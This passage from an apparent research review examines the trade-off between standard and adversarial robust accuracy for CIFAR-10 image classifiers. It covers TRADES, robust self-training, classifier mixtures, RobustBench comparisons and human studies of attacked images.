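Standard error is the share of unmodified images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error, also called the robustness gap, is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. For Mądry's network, standard error is 12.86% and boundary error is 43.10%, which add up to 55.96%.

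The TRADES loss has a term for each part. If $p_\theta(x)$ stands for the probabilities that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the ten classes, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L\big(p_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any change in the output under attack, which pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The second term's weight is $\beta$, written $\lambda$ in the experiments on network width.

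Zhang's team trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of $\beta$ and attacked it with PGD at a budget of 0.031.

| $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As robust accuracy rises, each additional point comes with a larger loss of standard accuracy. From the first row to the second, standard accuracy falls by 3.4 points while robust accuracy rises by 15, but from the fourth to the fifth, a 3.5-point drop in standard accuracy comes with a gain of only 2.4 points in robust accuracy. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, standard accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of $\beta$.

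The table covers only one small network and one training set, so it can't show that better combinations of standard and robust accuracy are impossible. Wu's vision transformer, which was also trained with the TRADES loss, scores much higher than every row in both columns.

The TRADES paper uses its own toy example to argue that some conflict is unavoidable. Points lie on a line divided into strips as wide as the attacker's budget, and the correct label alternates between strips. A classifier that labels every point correctly has a boundary within the attacker's reach of each one, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a robust error of 50%. The example requires opposite classes to be closer together than the attacker can reach, but CIFAR-10 images from different classes are farther apart than that.

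### How much the separation of classes proves

Yang and colleagues instead concluded from that separation that the trade-off must come from the training methods, since some classifier is both accurate and robust on the CIFAR-10 images.

This argument rules out the strips, but not the distribution with weak features. In a sample of 60,000 examples from that distribution, with 3,072 noisy features, the closest two examples of different classes would be about 3.8 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Robustness on the sample requires a separation of only twice the attacker's budget, and 3.8 is roughly 18 times that. Some classifier would therefore be accurate and robust on the whole sample, but the trade-off would still be unavoidable on new examples. CIFAR-10 could likewise have well-separated classes and still have an unavoidable trade-off on new images.

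### A cost that comes from too little data

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) disputed the premise of the impossibility examples that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Researchers choose perturbations that people barely notice, so a person is presumably such a classifier. The paper showed that adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even when a perfect robust rule exists, simply because the training set is finite.

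In a small linear problem, three numbers describe each example, and the correct answer always equals the first. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit its data.

1. It sees the example (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 0, and chooses the weights (0, 0, 0).
2. It then sees (1, 1, 0), whose answer is 1, and the smallest weights that fit both are (½, ½, 0).
3. The weight on the first number is now closer to the true value of 1, but the weight on the second has moved away from its true value of 0.
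4. If the first number has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75.

Adding one example with a correct answer nearly tripled the error. Adversarially perturbed training images are also extra examples with correct answers. They teach the network to classify correctly near each photograph, but to fit them it may give up a simpler pattern that worked well elsewhere. With enough varied data, the learner would find the true weights and the extra error would disappear.

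Raghunathan and colleagues studied robust self-training, Carmon's procedure for using half a million unlabelled photographs. An ordinary network labels the photographs, which keeps the robust network's predictions close to those of an accurate network. They proved that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method never has a higher standard error than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its standard error. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with WideResNets, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

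| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised the standard and robust accuracy of both robust methods. They also helped the ordinary network, so the fair comparison is between each robust method and the ordinary network in the same half of the table. Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. For TRADES, the drop was 11.2 points without them and 6.7 with them. Adding the half a million images therefore reduced the drop by about two fifths for both methods.

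The two camps also disagree about what happens as the training set grows. In Tsipras's experiments, adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but began to reduce it as more were added. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the drop in standard accuracy shrinks as the number of labelled images rises. A theoretical analysis they cite, by Min and colleagues, is consistent with both results. In that analysis, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then disappears if the attacker is weak, but it never disappears if the attacker is strong enough to change the true answer.

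The effect on standard accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. Raghunathan's team trained another WideResNet to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Its accuracy under the worst of these rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and its standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%. Adding unlabelled images to the training data raised the two figures to 75.1% and 95.8%. Robustness therefore doesn't lower standard accuracy in general, but only for changes such as those within the 8/255 budget, which can erase information useful to a classifier.

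### The leaderboard's flattering comparison

On RobustBench, Bartoldson's robust network has a standard accuracy of 93.68%, only 1.1 points below the ordinary baseline of 94.78%. The comparison favors the robust network, which has about ten times as many parameters and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Ordinary networks also gain from extra images, as the table above shows.

The best ordinary classifiers are also far more accurate than this baseline. Bunzel compared the 98 robust models on the list with the best ordinary classifier, which has an accuracy of 99.50%. The robust models were 12.01 points behind on average, and the ten most robust were 5.85 points behind. This comparison is unfair to the robust models, because the best ordinary classifiers use different architectures. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were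 7.59 points behind on average, and the 41 with an exact architectural match were 7.92 points behind. Even these pairs may differ in their training images, since about a quarter of the robust models used additional data.

The error rate on unmodified images has fallen by a smaller factor for robust classifiers than for ordinary ones. It halved from 12.9% for Mądry's network to 6.3% for Bartoldson's. Among ordinary classifiers, it fell eightfold, from 4.0% for a WideResNet in 2016 to 0.5% for the best classifier now.

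The most useful comparison would be between two copies of a large network trained on the same synthetic images, one with attacks and one without. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for a network with Bartoldson's architecture trained without attacks.

### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Another approach is to leave both networks as they are and combine their answers. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities of an ordinary network $g$ and a robust network $h$:

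$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x)\quad\text{for each class } i .$$

An attacker can push $g$'s probability for a wrong class to nearly 1, but $g$ has a weight of only $1-\alpha$ in the combined output. The combined prediction is still correct whenever the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds that of every other class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. In a ResNet-18 with adversarial training, the top class led the runner-up by 0.77 on average when the network classified an image correctly under a PGD attack, but by only 0.43 when it misclassified an unmodified image.

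The next table gives made-up probabilities for two pictures of cats, chosen to match those leads, with $\alpha=0.6$. Each cell gives the probability of "cat" and then of "dog".

| Picture | Ordinary network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 0.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.46 |
| Unmodified | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.39 |

Each network corrects the other's mistake. To do better than a fixed $\alpha$, Bai's team trained a third network that takes the activations of both as input and sets $\alpha$ for each image. They trained it on attacks aimed at the whole combination, because attackers had easily fooled earlier detectors of adversarial examples.

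The ordinary network, pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of other photographs, had 98.50% standard accuracy. The robust network, Wang's WideResNet-70-16, had 93.25% standard and 70.69% robust accuracy. The mixture reached 95.23% and 68.06%, a gain of 2.0 points in standard accuracy and a loss of 2.6 points in robust accuracy compared with the robust network alone. These results depend heavily on which robust network is used. A similar mixture using the original TRADES network gained 6.6 points of standard accuracy and lost 10.3 points of robust accuracy.

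*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network. It exaggerates the robust network's confidence pattern using a formula with three adjustable numbers and needs no further training. On RobustBench, the mixture has 95.19% standard accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack adapted to it.

A mixture of two TRADES networks, one with $\beta=0$ and one with $\beta=6$, had a clearly better combination of standard and robust accuracy than single networks trained with values in between, so TRADES alone does not find the best available compromises. But raising one accuracy in the mixtures still lowers the other, and their standard accuracy remains more than 3 points below that of the ordinary network they include. Some of their standard accuracy also comes from ImageNet photographs that were not used to train the robust network.

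Bai and Anderson's team also proved that an ideal choice of $\alpha$ would achieve both the ordinary network's standard accuracy and the robust network's robust accuracy, provided that no attacked image could belong to two classes. The ideal rule uses the ordinary network exactly when that network is correct, so applying the rule requires already knowing the correct answer. The result proves no more about new photographs than the separation of classes does.

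### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Wu's vision transformer overtook both mixtures, reaching 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy with a single network and no photographs from outside CIFAR-10. The diffusion features that Huang and colleagues used in February 2026 also raised both accuracies. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports improving both over comparable methods by teaching networks when to rely on an object's background. These gains show that earlier networks could have been better on both measures, but not how much improvement is still possible.

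Within a single method, standard and robust accuracy often still trade off. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network against several perturbation budgets and varies how often it sees unmodified images. Showing them more often raised a WideResNet-28-10's standard accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered its robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. The same change raised both accuracies in a ResNet-18. *Robust Alignment* (2026) ranks methods by the mean of standard and robust accuracy, which weights the two equally.

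Recent theory gives different answers about whether robustness must reduce standard accuracy, depending on the assumptions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a trade-off remains even with unlimited data when each class is normally distributed. According to *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for a range of perturbation budgets, no method can learn both standard and robust classification at the best possible rate for each across a whole family of distributions. However, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites a proof that adversarial training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible standard error as the budget shrinks to zero. None of these results determines whether 8/255 is a small budget for CIFAR-10.

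The evidence rules out the strongest version of the trade-off, in which a network must be fragile to be about 95% accurate. Wu's transformer is more accurate than RobustBench's ordinary network and withstands attacks on three quarters of the test images. No one knows whether a robust classifier could reach 99.5% standard accuracy. In Tsipras's toy distribution with $p=95\%$, a classifier with the transformer's standard accuracy could have a robust accuracy of up to 80.6%, but one with 99.5% standard accuracy could have at most 9.5%. Current results are compatible with either a severe trade-off near 100% standard accuracy or no trade-off at all.

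## Human performance on attacked images

RobustBench scores classifiers on the assumption that a change of at most 8/255 never alters what a person would see. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption on the images that had fooled their record network and concluded that it fails for about 7% of the test set.

### Three people, GPT-4 and 2,629 images

Under AutoAttack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled both the attacked and original versions of these images, and marked their confidence in each answer as high or low. They worked at their own pace, in batches of 100 over several days. GPT-4, in a version that accepts images, labelled only the attacked versions.

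On average, the three people labeled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. Each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 points. GPT-4 got 44.12% of the attacked images right. To estimate accuracy on the whole test set, the team assumed that all three people and GPT-4 would have been right on the other 7,371 images. That assumption gives 90.46% for the average person and 85.31% for GPT-4. The human figure is close to the plateau near 90% that the team's scaling law predicts.

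Many of these photographs were hard to classify even before the attack, and the three people misclassified about 11% of the originals. Their estimated accuracy is 9.5 points below 100%. Errors on the originals account for about 3 of those points, and the attack accounts for the other 6.5.

The team then tried to identify the images that no longer show their labelled class. They called an image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge gave it with high confidence. A single correct answer without high confidence was not enough, because a judge can guess correctly by luck. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

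For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network. In the published examples, the attack had added what looked like parts of a bird, a deer or a dog to photographs of something else. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object.

| | All images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson's network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

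Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy by 5.8 points and the human estimate by about as much, so the network is still 17 points behind.

Attacks used in training can also produce invalid images. In one example, ten steps of PGD changed an image of a horse into one that could be either a horse or a dog, and adversarial training would teach the network to label it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training, but they have only preliminary evidence that this is a problem.

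### How reliable the estimates are

The study had only three judges, and they knew that they were looking at attacked images. The team put some of the images in an online quiz so that others could add to the results, but no independent group seems to have published a replication.

The rule for validity is also lenient. If an attacked image could equally well be a cat or a dog, and each of the four judges picks one at random, at least two will pick the original label 69% of the time, and the image will count as valid. Under a stricter rule, more than 727 images would have counted as invalid.

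The human estimate of 90.46% is probably too high. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the attacker optimised the images to fool the network, not the judges. An attacker who could compute gradients for a person's visual system would presumably do more damage. People would also misread some of the other 7,371 images. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students labelled the unmodified test set, with six students per image and no time limit. Their average accuracy was 93.91%, or about 610 errors in 10,000 images. Bartoldson's judges made about 300 errors on the originals of the 2,629 images. If they were as accurate overall as the students, they would make about 310 more on the rest, and the estimate would fall to about 87%. The close match between the 90.46% estimate and the scaling law's prediction is therefore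 weak support for either number.

The 25-point drop in human accuracy may understate the effect of the attack. AutoAttack normally leaves an image unchanged if the network already misclassifies it, and this network misclassifies 632 unmodified test images. If the team ran AutoAttack this way, about a quarter of the images counted as attacked were unchanged, and human accuracy on the others fell by about 33 points.

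The corrected score of 79.49% has a different problem, which is that an invalid attacked image does not prove that the network is robust on that photograph. AutoAttack stops once it finds a change that fools the network, and another change within the budget might have fooled the network while leaving the object recognisable. If attackers could use only changes that keep the object recognisable, the network's robust accuracy on all 10,000 photographs would be between 73.71% and 80.98%. It would reach the higher figure only if it correctly classified all 727 photographs whose attacked images were invalid.

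A classifier may also be able to recover a label that people cannot see. On unmodified photographs, the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% accuracy, well above the students' 93.91%, so they must use information that people miss. According to the distances Yang and colleagues measured, an attack can make a horse look like a dog to people without bringing it close to any dog photograph in the training set. The 727 images therefore show that the benchmark requires more than human vision can do, but they don't show that no classifier could label them correctly.

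### Perturbations that affect people

Experiments on larger photographs help explain why the images fooled the judges. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye to each of ten ImageNet networks, then attacked all ten at once. They showed the resulting images to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations were as large as 32/255, four times the CIFAR-10 budget.

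People made more errors on the attacked images than on the originals. They also made more errors on the attacked images than on control images with the same perturbation flipped upside down, so lower image quality was not the only cause. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat or dog for an airplane, and they tended to choose the class that the attacker had aimed for. Elsayed and colleagues judged that viewers with unlimited time would generally not be fooled.

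Later experiments found a small effect even without a time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With perturbations of 2/255, people chose the version that the attacker had pushed towards "cat" 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that the attacker had not used chose that version 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at 16/255.

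Perturbations made with robust networks affect people far more than those made with ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and several adversarially trained ones, then asked people to sort the altered photographs into nine classes after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations made with the ordinary network barely changed the answers, while those made with a robust network changed about 90% of them. When the attacker aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar results.

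An ℓ2 budget of 30 sounds enormous next to the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but these photographs have 150,528 input values. Spread evenly, it comes to

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.077,$$

or about 20/255 per value, two and a half times the usual ℓ∞ budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 8/255 is enough to change what people see. But a CIFAR-10 image has only a forty-ninth as many pixels, so there is much less detail that an attacker would have to override.

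This difference between ordinary and robust networks fits the earlier finding that attacks on robust networks concentrate on broad shapes. Most faint patterns have little effect on a robust network, so the attacker has to change something closer to what people look at. The number of invalid images therefore depends on the network under attack. An attack on a weaker network would probably produce fewer than 727 invalid images, so there is no fixed list to delete from the benchmark.

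According to *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, people and networks agree only weakly on adversarial images, and much of that agreement comes from people making educated guesses from a few answer choices. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement fell nearly to chance. Bartoldson's judges chose from ten answers, so some of the judgments behind the "deceptive" label may also have been guesses, although the judges' confidence ratings partly guard against this.

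### Disagreement about unmodified photographs

The labels that Peterson and colleagues collected for the unmodified test set show which photographs were unclear to begin with. The researchers asked 2,571 people to label 200 images each, enlarged to 160 × 160 pixels, as quickly and accurately as possible but with no time limit. This gave 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image.

Most people agreed on most images. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, a 2022 paper, picked out 886 images on which people disagreed most. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, found that people most often confused cats with dogs, horses with deer, and automobiles with trucks. Networks have low robust accuracy on cats, dogs and deer but high robust accuracy on automobiles, so human confusion only partly predicts robust accuracy.

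The judges recognised about 89% of the original photographs, so ambiguity in the originals cannot explain most of the invalid images. Some of the published examples also involve classes that people seldom confuse. In one, the network classified a cat as a bird after the attack.

Peterson and colleagues also trained networks on the full range of human answers instead of a single label per image. These networks resisted attacks better than networks trained on standard labels. The experiment predates AutoAttack, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

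### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an informal demonstration that is the closest thing to an independent check of the human study. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images, made with perturbations of at most 8/255 against a version of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence on CIFAR-100. Given a short list of classes, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. The demonstration doesn't establish how often people make the same mistakes as the network, because it used only two chosen images and a short list of answers.

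*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey that tested whether people can tell that an image has been altered, not whether the alteration makes them misidentify what it shows. Participants saw bird photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, either unaltered or with perturbations of 1/255 to 8/255, and had to decide whether each one was perturbed. The researchers first showed them an 8/255 image as an example of a highly perturbed one, so the researchers evidently considered the usual budget visible.

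*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) studied the reverse case, in which large, visible changes leave the network's answer correct but make the object hard for people to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the attacked network stayed at 100% accuracy while a separate network, standing in for a human viewer, fell to about 49%. A pilot with five people supported the result, and adversarial training did not prevent it. These changes are much larger than 8/255, but they show that a network's correct answer does not guarantee that a person could recognise the image. Bartoldson's estimate treats a correct answer as that guarantee for 7,371 images.

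Robust networks also do not necessarily categorise images as people do, according to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026), a study of ImageNet classifiers.

Newer multimodal models would probably recognise more of the 2,629 images than GPT-4 did. *MMDT* (2025) tested such models on other attacked images and found that GPT-4o was more accurate than the earlier GPT-4V on both ordinary and attacked images. No one seems to have published a test of the leading 2026 models on Bartoldson's images. A high score would show that the labels can still be recovered from the attacked images, but not that the models are robust, because the attack targeted a different network.

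### How much of the gap invalid images explain

Bartoldson's network classifies 9,368 unmodified images correctly and 7,371 under attack, so the attack turns 1,997 correct answers into errors. If all 727 invalid images are among these, they explain 36% of the gap between standard and robust accuracy, or 7.3 of its 20 points. The true share by this rule is probably lower, because the network misclassified some of the 727 before the attack and might fail on others under a change that doesn't fool people. A stricter rule or a larger group of judges could raise the share. A reasonable estimate is that the benchmark's flaws account for at most about a third of the gap, with a wide margin of error.

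The attack fools the network on at least 1,270 photographs whose correct class the judges could still identify. For ordinary networks, flaws in the test explain almost none of the fall from about 95% accuracy to zero, because perturbations made with such networks barely affect people even at sizes well above 8/255.
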